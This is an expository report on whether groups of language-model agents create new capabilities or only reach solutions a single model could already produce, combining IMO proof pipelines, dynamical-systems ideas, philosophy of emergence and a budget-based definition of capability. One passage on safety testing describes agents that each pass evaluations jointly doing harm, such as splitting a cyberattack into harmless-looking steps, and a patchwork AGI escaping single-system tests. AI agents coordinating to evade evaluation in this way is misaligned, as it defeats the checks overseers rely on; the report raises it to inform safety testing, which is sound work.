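# Emergence in multi-agent systems: new capabilities, or access to solutions that already existed

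## The question and the background it needs

A multi-agent system is a collection of agents (animals, people, robots, programs) that act on one another or on a shared environment. Researchers call behaviour emergent when the group shows it but no member shows it alone, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. In recent years the agents have increasingly been large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, and groups of them now solve problems on which a single model fails. It is not obvious whether the interaction created a capability that did not exist before in any form, or made likely a solution that a single model could already have produced but almost never did.

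In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used the same language model as both solver and verifier on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems that require full proofs. The solver writes a proof and tries to improve it. The verifier, told to find faults but not fix them, checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report, which the solver uses to revise the proof. The loop ends when a proof passes the verifier five times or when faults persist after repeated revision. The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In a separate evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked its own best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

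Nobody retrained the models in between. Huang and Yang conclude that the pipeline converts "latent capabilities" into rigorous proofs, so they favor the view that the solutions already existed. They also point out that some of the gain may simply come from more reasoning time. Gemini could spend at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on one query and nearly always used them up on the first draft, and each further step gave it up to 32,768 more.

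Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* that a single agent running GPT-5.6 solved all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, so the gap between single agents and multi-agent systems has closed on that contest. It has reopened on harder problems. On 100 research-level theorems with computer-checked proofs, a single agent stalled at 34 after about 30 hours, while a system of worker and reviewer sessions reached 63 over 150 hours. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction either, because the system could also consult a library of proved lemmas and, as Zhang and colleagues concede, their longer runs use more computation.

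### Two readings

The accessibility reading holds that interaction adds no solutions and only changes which existing ones the system reaches. Scofield (2026) gives an unusually explicit version in *Multi-Agent Constraint Factorization Reveals Latent Invariant Solution Structure*. In this model, all agents see the same problem and dialog, and none has private information. They differ in their personas, which determine the requirements each may check and repair. For example, one might check only cost and another only legality. The agents take turns revising a shared draft. Under certain mathematical conditions, the draft settles among the candidates that meet every requirement. A single agent that trades off all the requirements in one step can instead settle on a compromise that breaks some of them. Because the candidates that meet every requirement existed from the start, Scofield describes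 emergence as "a change in dynamical accessibility" rather than the creation of new solutions.

Scofield's results concern where the process ends up if it runs indefinitely. Scofield acknowledges that they do not cover performance in finite time, so they give no probability that a real group finds a good answer in twenty turns. The results also depend on what the single agent does. Scofield grants that an agent able to enforce every requirement exactly and at once would gain nothing from being split up. A single model that checked the requirements one by one would also seem to be running the same process as the group. The argument is theoretical and includes no trial on actual language models.

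The creation reading holds that interaction gives the group a capability that did not exist before in any form. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define emergent behaviours as those that a whole of interacting parts exhibits and that none of the parts exhibits "when viewed individually". This definition excludes mere accumulation. Elsewhere they make a stronger claim, describing capabilities or goals "that no individual agent possesses". Much of the dispute turns on the difference between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model that would find a proof once in a million attempts will not exhibit the ability to prove the theorem in any ordinary test, but whether it possesses that ability depends on what one means by the word. The definition alone is therefore compatible with the accessibility reading, and only the claim about possession goes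 beyond it. Hammond and colleagues call the discussion speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents such as those that run on language models.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, put a similar idea into symbols. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy of agent $i$ (its rule for choosing actions), $\pi$ the joint policy of all $N$ agents, and $\mathcal{F}$ a specification that a policy either meets or fails. The system has an emergent property when

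$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Altmann and colleagues have failures in mind: agents that each behave correctly in isolation and go wrong together. Applied to successes, the condition is weaker than the creation reading needs. The right-hand side is false as soon as one member fails, so a strong agent paired with a useless one would count as emergent whenever the pair succeeds. For a created capability, every member has to fail.

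In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend the creation reading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of less general agents with complementary skills, whereas most safety research assumes it will arrive as one system. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A coordinates, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures from the filings, D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes the summary. They write that the collective has a capability that no constituent holds. They also suggest that a patchwork AGI could be recognised by its routinely solving tasks that no constituent can solve alone, across a wide enough range of domains.

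The financial example doesn't show that interaction contributed anything beyond pooled tools, because B, C and D differ from A largely in which tools they have. With the search engine, the document parser and the code interpreter, A might well write the report alone. The group can do the task either way, and that may be enough for someone worried about what agent networks can do. The criterion is also incomplete, because whether an agent "cannot solve" a task alone depends on its number of attempts and its budget, and Tomašev and colleagues specify neither.

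The two accounts partly describe different systems. Scofield's agents have identical information, while the agents in a patchwork have different skills and tools, and each account is most convincing for the systems it describes. The disputed case is the olympiad example, where copies of one model work on one problem and have no separate knowledge or skills to pool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Hammond and colleagues, that groups can use debate and refinement to reach solutions that "transcend what any single agent could produce alone". If that is true even of identical copies with identical information, the accessibility reading is wrong.

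### Language-model agents and what they share

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these numbers start out random, and that during training an algorithm adjusts them to make the model more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

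In use, the model takes in a text and assigns a score $z_i$ to every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favors high-scoring tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores 2 and 1. At $\tau = 1$, the second token comes up about 27% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$, the setting Huang and Yang chose for Gemini and Grok, it comes up about once in 22,000 draws.

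Because of the random draws, a model can answer the same question differently each time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The formula never yields exactly zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing, unless the operator excludes the least likely tokens, as many do. That chance can be tiny. One particular text of a proof, with 2,000 tokens that each have probability 0.99, would appear about twice in a billion attempts. Many different texts can express the same proof, though, and the chance of getting any of them is the sum of their probabilities.

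Repetition alone can therefore improve results. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes the simplest scheme, which is to ask a small model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This can beat a single call to a much stronger model, even though the answers never influence one another. So a group outperforming a single answer from one member does not by itself show that communication helped.

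An agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a bare call to the model, which returns text; an agent with tools, which can read files, run code and check intermediate results; and a workflow that coordinates several agent sessions. The agents in this literature are often one model given different prompts, the instructions placed at the start of its text. In CAMEL, an early framework described in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), both agents come from one model and differ mainly in their prompts. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had a single model play all five doctors on a diagnostic panel, one of whom keeps a ranked list of hypotheses while another argues against the leading one. OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of difficult cases correctly by itself and 85.5% in the panel's most accurate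 configuration. The system also combined several responses, so debate among the personas is only one possible explanation for the gain.

Systems differ in what their agents share, which is not always a full transcript. Scofield treats the entire dialog as shared. Zhang and colleagues give the reviewer the candidate proof and a summary of the round, but withhold the worker's reasoning and conversation history to keep the reviewer from anchoring on the worker's mistakes. In the experiments of *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the agents exchanged values through a memory store that nobody had told them was shared, and they succeeded jointly only through that store. Agents are also limited by their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*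 (2026) notes how small the windows of early models were. Splitting a long job among agents gives each its own window, an advantage that does not depend on debate.

With fixed weights, one agent can affect another only by changing what the other reads, or the files and tools it works with. A bug report becomes part of the solver's input, and every later token depends on it, so a proof that was very unlikely before the report can become probable after it. Training agents together, by contrast, changes the weights themselves. Hammond and colleagues set aside cases in which an individual agent learns a skill, such as tool use, under pressure from other agents in its environment. The agent keeps that skill when the others leave.

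### States, trajectories and attractors

Scofield's phrase "dynamical accessibility" comes from the theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change step by step according to a rule. One example is a ball on a hilly surface under a layer of syrup, which makes it creep downhill without gathering speed. The ball's position is its state, the set of all positions is the state space, and the path it takes is its trajectory. A fixed point is a position where the ball stays if it is placed exactly there. Valley floors and hilltops are both fixed points, but the slightest nudge sends the ball away from a hilltop for good. A valley floor is also an attractor, because a ball released nearby moves towards it. Its basin is the set of starting positions from which the ball ends up there.

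In one dimension a rule of this kind might be

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.1\,(x_k^3 - x_k),$$

with valleys at $-1$ and $1$ and a hilltop at $0$. A ball released at 0.5 moves to 0.54, then 0.58, and on towards 1. So does a ball from any other start between 0 and 3. If the acceptable solution happens to lie at $-1$, none of these balls will ever find it, though $-1$ is as much a part of the state space as any other point.

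One can get the ball to $-1$ by releasing it on the other side of the hill, or by shaking the surface until it hops across. One can also change the rule, which reshapes the hills and may create a valley where there used to be a slope. This last possibility is awkward for both readings, because the position was always on the map, as the accessibility reading has it, but the valley is new. Even if the parties agree on the terrain, they still need to say whether a capability is a place on the map or a tendency to end up there before they can settle the dispute.

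For a group of language models, the state is the text they are working on, each turn is a step, and a fixed point is a text that further turns leave unchanged in substance. Huang and Yang's stopping rule is a rough practical test for a fixed point, since the loop has stopped altering a proof that survives five verifications. The analogy is imperfect because a transcript grows with every message, so Scofield has to assume an abstract encoding that maps each dialog to a point, though the theory doesn't require anyone to be able to compute it. Random sampling also perturbs the state at every step, which blurs the edges of the basins, so one can give only the probability that a given start leads to a given basin.

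### Why the answer matters

In research on single models, "emergent abilities" usually means skills that appear abruptly as models grow. CSET describes a dispute over whether the abruptness is real or comes from scoring that gives no partial credit. That dispute is about how large models differ from small ones, while this report is about how a group of models of a fixed size differs from its individual members.

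The question matters in practice for safety testing. Developers mostly test models for dangerous abilities one at a time. Hammond and colleagues warn that models that each pass can still do harm together, for instance when a cyberattack is split into steps that each look harmless. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork AGI that formed spontaneously might go unrecognised, because standard evaluations examine one system.

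The right remedy depends on which reading is correct. If interaction only makes existing solutions more likely, testers could in principle expose a group's abilities by testing one model with more samples, better prompts and a verifier loop. If interaction creates capabilities, no amount of work on a single model will be enough, and testers have to assemble the groups that people will deploy. Testers can't distinguish the two situations from a failed search on one model because, as CSET points out, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

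## Weak emergence, strong emergence and latent powers

Philosophers debated this question about chemical compounds and living bodies long before anyone built artificial agents. A whole often does something that none of its parts does. Either the whole has a power of its own, or the parts always had the power but it appeared only when they were combined.

### From Mill to Bedau

John Stuart Mill framed the problem in *A System of Logic* (1843). When two forces push a body, their joint effect is the sum of the effects each would have alone, and Mill called the laws behind such cases homopathic. Chemistry is different, because the properties of water are not the sum of those of hydrogen and oxygen. Mill thought that living bodies also follow non-additive laws, which he called heteropathic. According to *Emergent Properties* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that these laws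 supplement the basic laws of physics, which remain in force.

C. D. Broad developed the idea furthest, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He called a property of a whole emergent if the parts and their arrangement completely determine it but nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from full knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. For example, Broad thought someone could know everything about sodium, chlorine and all their other compounds and still be unable to work out that common salt dissolves in water. They would have to observe this and accept it as a basic law. This test is much harder to meet than the condition that no part shows the property alone, because the investigator may study the parts in every combination except the one in question.

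Quantum mechanics soon undermined the chemical examples by explaining how atoms bond. *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (Wilson, 2024), a summary of a 2021 book, describes a second setback. Mill and Broad took non-additive, unpredictable behaviour as a sign of something fundamentally new, but researchers later discovered and built systems that behave this way and clearly contain no new forces or laws.

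Conway's Game of Life is a well-known example. It runs on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead square comes alive if exactly three are, and all other squares die or stay dead. Three live squares in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever, so anyone can give their state after a million steps by noting that a million is even. A different starting pattern, the five-square "R-pentomino", changes irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles into repetitive behaviour. The rules determine that number, but people learned it by running the steps.

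Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, built a definition on such cases. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale facts and rules, but only by simulation. Bedau calls this form "innocent" because it needs nothing beyond the parts and their interactions. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that the definition describes what people can work out rather than the world itself, and answers it with a metaphysical version of the definition. The objection seems fair if "only by simulation" means that nobody has found a shortcut, but much weaker if it means that none exists.

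David Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles but deducible from them in principle, and strongly emergent if it is not deducible even in principle. Chalmers and Bedau agree on strong emergence, but Chalmers's weak emergence depends on what an observer expects, while Bedau's depends on how long the derivation has to be. A surprising result with a short derivation is therefore weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense but not in Bedau's. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, nonetheless treats the two usages as the same.

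### Kim's exclusion argument

Anyone who claims that wholes have powers of their own has to explain downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts. Jaegwon Kim argued that physical causes already account for the effects attributed to it. Suppose that thirst causes a hand to reach for a glass. Thirst depends on some state of the brain, and the movement of the hand is a physical event, so it has a physical cause, presumably that same brain state. If thirst and the brain state are different things, the movement has two causes, each sufficient by itself. The same problem arises when thirst causes another mental state, such as a desire to drink. The desire depends on a later brain state, which the earlier brain state causes, so the earlier brain state already brings about the desire.

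Wilson sets the argument out as six premises that cannot all be true and matches each to the position that rejects it.

| Premise | What it asserts | Who rejects it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Higher-level features depend on lower-level physical features at the same time | Substance dualists: the mind does not depend on the body in this way, so no rival cause lies beneath it |
| Reality | Both kinds of feature exist | Eliminativists: there are no such higher-level features |
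| Efficacy | Higher-level features cause things | Epiphenomenalists: they are by-products without effects |
| Distinctness | Higher-level features differ from their bases | Reductive physicalists, including Kim: thirst simply is the brain state |
| Physical causal closure | Whatever happens at the lower physical level has a sufficient cause at that same level | Strong emergentists: some physical effects need a higher-level cause |
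| Non-overdetermination | Effects do not have two separate sufficient causes at once, except in coincidences such as two rocks hitting one window | Weak emergentists: the two causes are so closely related that there is no coincidence |

The first four replies avoid the double cause, but only the last two keep the idea that a whole can depend on its parts and still make a difference of its own.

Defenders of strong emergence have to find physical effects that lower-level causes don't fully explain. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such effects. Wilson thinks this is overstated and points out that a new force wouldn't contradict existing physics, because equations such as $F = ma$ apply to whatever forces there are. Physicists have posited a new force before, when beta decay, a form of radioactivity, seemed to violate conservation laws.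 That force, the weak nuclear interaction, operates inside composite nuclei. This precedent makes strong emergence a respectable hypothesis, though Wilson grants that, outside the mind, it currently has little support in complex systems.

### Wilson's two conditions

Wilson restates the last two replies as conditions on powers. A power is simply what a feature can contribute to causing: a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and falls when dropped because it has mass. Let $S$ be a higher-level feature on a particular occasion, $P$ the lower-level feature on which it depends at that time, and $\Pi(S)$ and $\Pi(P)$ the sets of powers the two have on that occasion. In this notation:

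- $S$ is weakly emergent from $P$ if its powers are a non-empty proper subset of the powers of $P$, that is, $\emptyset \neq \Pi(S) \subsetneq \Pi(P)$.
- $S$ is strongly emergent from $P$ if it has at least one power not identical with any power of $P$, that is, $\Pi(S) \not\subseteq \Pi(P)$.

$S$ would do nothing distinctive if the two sets were equal, and nothing at all if $\Pi(S)$ were empty. Wilson concludes that these are the only two genuine forms of emergence.

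Wilson counts having fewer powers as a kind of independence. This is odd, but the smaller set is meant to pick out what makes the difference. If a slightly different brain state had produced the thirst, the person would still have reached for the drink, so the details specific to the actual brain state don't matter to the reaching. This also removes the double cause, because thirst and the brain state share the single power that moves the hand. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, argues that the advantages of this solution come with greater drawbacks than it appears. Other critics ask why anyone should count thirst as a further thing that exists when one could treat it as a coarse pattern in the physics. Wilson replies that the burden of proof is on those who deny that things are as they appear, and says openly that the aim is to show emergentists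 how to keep their position, not to refute their opponents.

In both conditions, $P$ is a feature of the whole arrangement of parts and, as Wilson states explicitly, not of any single component. Tomašev and colleagues write that a network of agents can have a capability that no constituent holds. That can be true without strong emergence, because the right base for comparison is the complete network, including its models, prompts, tools and message routes. The capability would be strongly emergent only if it included a power that the complete network, described at the lower level, lacks.

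### Latent powers

Sydney Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, answers Kim by locating the new powers in the parts. He distinguishes two sorts of power that the smallest physical things would have if emergence occurs. "Micro-manifest" powers account for their behaviour in ordinary circumstances. "Micro-latent" powers show themselves only when the things combine in the special ways that give rise to emergent properties. On this view, an electron in a brain might help to produce a thought through a power it would also have in a rock, where that power would never show itself.

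The whole then has a structural property that one can specify only by mentioning the latent powers of its parts. When the whole affects its parts a moment later, those latent powers produce the effect, so Shoemaker concludes that downward causation over time poses no problem. Whether physical causal closure holds depends on whether a latent power that shows only in brains counts as physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the view under strong emergence, which suggests that many would not count such a power as physical.

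If this move works for thoughts, it seems to work for everything. Taylor's *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* gives the general form. Suppose that parts $a$ and $b$, in relation $r$, form a whole with a new power $p$. Then $a$ has, even when $b is absent, the disposition to yield a whole with power $p$ whenever it stands in relation $r$ to $b$. Once this disposition counts as one of $a$'s properties, $p$ is no longer new. For example, sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound with chlorine. Anyone who knows this about sodium can deduce that the compound dissolves in water, a deduction Broad thought impossible.

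The recipe would settle the dispute about agents by implying that interaction never creates anything, because each model already had the latent power to help achieve, in such a group, whatever the group achieves. Nothing about the group could count against this conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust it.

Defenders of strong emergence have tried to block the recipe. Umut Baysan and Wilson suggest that the whole has the new power directly, while the parts have it only indirectly, as a precondition of the whole, much as an early link in a causal chain is a less direct cause than a late one. Taylor objects that the passage of time explains which cause in a chain is more direct, and nothing comparable separates a whole from its parts at a single moment. Baysan and Wilson also propose to count a power as new relative to a list of fundamental forces. A power that rests on a force outside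 the list would then be new, even if the parts inherit it once that force is added. Taylor objects that this account relies entirely on the difference between physical and non-physical forces, so the account of emergence adds nothing. Taylor claims only that these objections weigh against the defence, not that they refute it.

Taylor thinks the redescription explains nothing. "Sodium and chlorine form a soluble compound because sodium is disposed to form a soluble compound with chlorine" repeats the fact as its own explanation. Taylor therefore defines a property of a whole as emergent if there is no available explanation of why parts in that relation always produce it. Quantum chemistry provides such an explanation, but listing a latent disposition doesn't. By this standard, the accessibility reading needs a mechanism by which interaction brings out what the agents could already do. Scofield's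 model is at least an attempt at one, since it derives the group's final draft from the separate rules that the agents apply.

The redescription may also require extra powers. *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers* (Carruth, 2018) shows that this depends on how one counts them. Some philosophers hold that one power can have many different manifestations. A ball's roundness, for instance, makes it roll, dents clay and shapes the light it reflects. If so, one should expect surprising behaviour in new combinations, and there is little reason to posit anything new in the whole. Others hold that each power has exactly one kind of manifestation, which makes novel behaviour evidence of a novel power. If powers also work only in partnership, the parts may need a dedicated partner power for every emergent power they will ever serve. Carruth objects that this requires many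 extra powers and is somewhat ad hoc, and adds that it threatens the novelty it was meant to accommodate, because the parts would have been ready for the emergent power from the start.

A language model resembles Carruth's ball. It is one fixed function that gives different outputs for different inputs, and a bug report from another agent is one more input. It would be strange to credit the model with a separate power for every message it might receive, and the latent reading doesn't require this. To this extent, the latent reading fits models better than it fits sodium.

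The word "latent" is still ambiguous. Suppose two people each know half of a twelve-digit code to a safe. Each has a latent power in Shoemaker's sense, because each can open the safe with the other's help. Each could also open it alone by guessing the missing six digits, with a one-in-a-million chance per guess. Huang and Yang's "latent capabilities" could refer to either kind of ability. A model may be able to write a proof once it reads the right criticism, or it may occasionally write the proof without any criticism. The collapse recipe shows only that the model can succeed with a partner, not how often it would succeed alone.

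### Exploring a space and transforming it

A similar dispute arose over creativity. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden described a conceptual space as the set of ideas that the rules of some style of thinking allow, such as the tunes possible in tonal music. People explore the space when they find ideas the rules already permit, and transform it when they change a rule so that they can have ideas that were impossible before. On Boden's account, Arnold Schoenberg transformed the space of tonal music by dropping the requirement that a piece have a home key.

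Geraint Wiggins (2006) put the distinction into a formal framework. It starts from a universe $U$ of all possible concepts. A set of rules $R$ selects the conceptual space,

$$C = \{u \in U : u \text{ satisfies } R\},$$

a method $T$ determines how the creator moves from one concept to the next, and a standard $E$ assigns value to what turns up. Exploration uses $T$ to search with $R$ fixed, and transformation changes $R$ or $T$. But rules are also things one can write down and search through. If one takes the set of all expressible rules as a new universe, with its own constraints, method and standard of value, then changing $R$ is just a move within that larger search. In Wiggins's framework, transformation is therefore exploration one level up.

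This resembles the collapse recipe but is more informative, because it specifies what the higher-level search requires. A composer who varies tunes within one key won't arrive at atonal music by varying them for longer. The composer also needs ways to propose new rules and to judge them, and a system may lack both. The framework also separates two changes that Boden's word "transformation" covers. A new $R$ admits concepts that the old rules excluded, while a new $T$ leaves the space unchanged but reaches different parts of it. Wiggins uses the term "generative uninspiration" for valuable concepts that the current method cannot find. On the accessibility reading, interaction between agents changes only $T$.

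Wiggins's result does not prove that reading, however, because the framework assumes that the universe $U$ already contains every possible concept, so nothing can be added to it. Likewise, the set of all texts already contains every text a language model could produce.

### What carries over to programs

Strong emergence is not an option for software. Strong emergentists avoid Kim's argument by denying physical causal closure, but a program has an analogue of closure by construction, because each step follows from the current state, the rules and any outside input. This holds even for a language model's random draws, because the rules fix their probabilities. Wilson accordingly says that strong emergence is clearly not at issue in artificial complex systems, however unpredictable they are.

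Two works seem to conflict with this conclusion. *Emergence's Collapse Problem* counts a property as strongly emergent whenever deducing it is physically impossible, for instance because a full description of the arrangement would take too much information, and finds strong emergence nearly everywhere. Whether or not that standard suits salt or brains, it does not make a running program's behaviour strongly emergent, because the computer carries out the deduction. In *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes appeal to Alan Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. The theorem rules out a universal forecasting method, but it does not prevent any particular step from being derived, and a group of agents with a fixed budget always stops.

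Bedau argues in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that weak emergence allows downward causation without the problems that Kim raised. Suppose, for example, that a debate leads one model to withdraw a mistaken step in a proof. The group affected its member through the messages the member read. One can still say that the debate caused the correction, in Wilson's weak sense, if the model would have made it however the others had worded their objection.

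So the creation reading cannot mean that the group has a power beyond what its models, prompts and connections jointly determine. The remaining dispute is within weak emergence, and Bedau's definition is too coarse to settle it. In practice, people find out what a single large model will write by running it, so the output of one model may already be weakly emergent from its weights. Suppose a group of agents produces a mathematical proof. A single model might have found the proof alone in a hundred more attempts, or it might almost never have written it without a message from an agent with information it lacked. Both cases follow from known rules, but they differ in how likely the single model was to succeed within its budget, and in whether the information behind the answer was available from one agent or only from several together.

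## Solution space, reach and capability defined

Estimating how likely a model was to find an answer alone requires first defining what counts as finding it and what resources the model may use. With the simplest definitions, the choice among them determines in advance whether a multi-agent result counts as a new capability or as access to a solution that already existed.

### The triviality problem

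Scofield defines the solution space as all candidate solutions consistent with the problem statement, whether or not anyone could list them. If the answer is a text, the candidates are strings of tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{10,000}$ strings of 2,000 tokens, including every proof of that length and every misprinted version of it. No group of agents can add a string to this set. If "the solution already existed" means only that it belongs to this set, then it is true of every solution to every problem.

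Requiring that the model could have produced the string barely helps, because softmax, the formula behind its probabilities, never yields zero, as *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) points out. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any reply that a real model gives to a prompt, yet it has almost no capabilities.

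Working systems do rule out some strings. If the operator lets the program draw only from the fifty highest-scoring tokens, a string that needs the fifty-first at any point has a probability of exactly zero. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that as temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token, so in the limit the model has only one possible answer to each prompt. Limits on output length also rule out any proof too long for the model to write in one pass.

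These zeros don't mark a useful boundary between old and new. If the operator raised the cut-off from fifty tokens to fifty-one, a vast number of strings would become possible without the model learning anything. The length limit is a more serious obstacle, because no number of separate passes overcomes it. But a single agent can get around it too, by saving its work to a file and continuing in a fresh session.

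Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the way it shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording. A language model may similarly fail to answer in the required format even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it can tell them apart. Defining a capability as whatever a system does by default ignores this distinction, so every effective prompt would create a new capability. For example, rewording a question at temperature zero may change the model's consistent answer from wrong to right, and this definition would count the change as a new capability.

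### Reach and capability

Both definitions leave out how probable success is and what it costs. Let $S$ be a system, $x$ a task and $B$ a budget, which might be a number of tokens, model calls or hours. The reach of $S$ is

$$R(S, x, B) = \Pr[\,S \text{ produces an acceptable answer to } x \text{ within } B\,].$$

The system $S$ includes its weights, prompts, sampling settings and tools, because all of them affect the probability. $S$ has the capability to do $x$ within $B$ if $R(S, x, B) > \theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold stated in advance.

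Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use a similar definition for single models. They count a question as accessible if the probability of a verified correct answer, under stated sampling settings, exceeds a small positive threshold. They use a threshold because, as noted above, many correct answers have a positive probability but are too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats a capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol".

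The right threshold depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to rely on a system's proofs might set it at 0.9. A safety tester would set it much lower for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, because Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which the model does it may be a concern.

The budget matters at least as much. If one attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts (the quantity that researchers report as pass@k, with $k$ for $n$) is

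$$1 - (1 - s)^n,$$

which approaches 1 for any $s$ above zero. Given unlimited time, even UNIFORM would write out every proof there is, so a claim about what a system can do is trivial again unless it comes with a budget. One also has to say whether any success among the attempts counts or whether the system must hand in a single answer. A model that writes one correct proof among a thousand wrong ones, and can't tell which it is, has high reach by the lenient rule and very little by the strict one.

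Wu and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts allowed per question can reverse which of two models scores higher. They tested a model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewarded answers an automatic checker accepted. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and the original model 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the original 40%. Someone who looked at only one of these results could conclude that training had added an ability or taken one away, depending on the number of attempts.

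A solution is *latent* in $S$ for budget $B$ if $S$ could produce it but almost never does within $B$. To define *created*, one needs a comparator $C$, the single system against which one judges the group $G$. Interaction creates a capability relative to $C$ if

$$R(G, x, B) > \theta \geq R(C, x, B_C),$$

where $B_C$ is the budget that the comparator gets. The two words don't exclude each other. A solution can be latent in a single model while the capability to find it is new in the group. In that case the accessibility reading is right that the solution was there, and the creation reading is right that something has changed. But beating one weak comparator doesn't establish the creation reading in full, because the capability might still have existed in some other form.

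### A proof of forty steps

Suppose a proof has 40 steps, a model guesses each step correctly with probability 1/2, and one wrong step ruins the proof. If the guesses are independent, the model writes a correct proof with probability $2^{-40}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-13}$. It would need about 1.1 trillion complete attempts on average to produce a correct proof, and a checker would have to recognise it.

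If a checker reports after each step whether the step is right, the model can repeat a step until it passes. Each step then takes two guesses on average, so the whole proof takes about 80. With a budget of 100 guesses, the model finishes 98% of the time. Without the checker, 100 guesses are enough for only two complete proofs, and the chance that either is correct is about 2 in a trillion.

Most of this gain depends on when the checks happen. If the checker runs only after every $b$ steps, and a failed block must be rewritten from the start, the expected number of guesses is $40 \times 2^b$. That is 80 guesses for $b = 1$, about 41,000 for $b = 10$, and 44 trillion if the checker runs only on finished proofs. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves results of this kind without assuming independent guesses. One task is to generate a string of $D$ binary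 digits with an even number of ones. Without a verifier for unfinished strings, any algorithm needs at least $2^{D-1}$ queries to the generator on average in the worst case. In another task, every string has a positive probability and finished strings are quick to check, but generating acceptable ones is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A positive probability therefore does not guarantee that anyone can find the string in a reasonable time.

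Relative to the model alone with 100 guesses, the checker created a capability at any sensible threshold. But the proof was also latent in the model, which wrote every step of it. A lone agent with the same checker gains exactly as much, because the improvement comes from feedback after each step and is the same whether a second agent or an ordinary program provides that feedback.

The result is sensitive to the quality of the checker and also depends on the model. If the checker accepts one in ten wrong steps, about 9% of the accepted steps are wrong, and the finished proof is correct only about 2% of the time. A model that got each step right with probability 0.99 would complete the proof unaided 67% of the time, so at a threshold of 1/2 it would already have the capability that the weaker model gains from the checker.

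### Why the size of the gap matters

The difference between 80 guesses and a trillion proofs matters for more than engineering. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that some gaps in the amount of computation are so large that we have to treat them as differences in kind, like the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Complexity theorists usually draw the line between running times that grow polynomially with the size of a problem, such as $n^2$, and those that grow exponentially, such as $2^n$. A proof of $n$ steps takes about $2n$ guesses with the step-by-step checker and $2^n$ complete attempts without it, so going from 40 steps to 80 doubles the first number and multiplies the second by about a trillion.

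Aaronson shows that familiar judgments already rely on this distinction. In 2011 the largest known prime number was $2^{43112609} - 1$. The next prime after it also exists, and one can write a program that is certain to find it, yet nobody would say that this prime was known. Aaronson suggests this is because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number and no known method of comparable speed that provably produces the second. The same reasoning counts against crediting a model with a proof merely because it would eventually write it.

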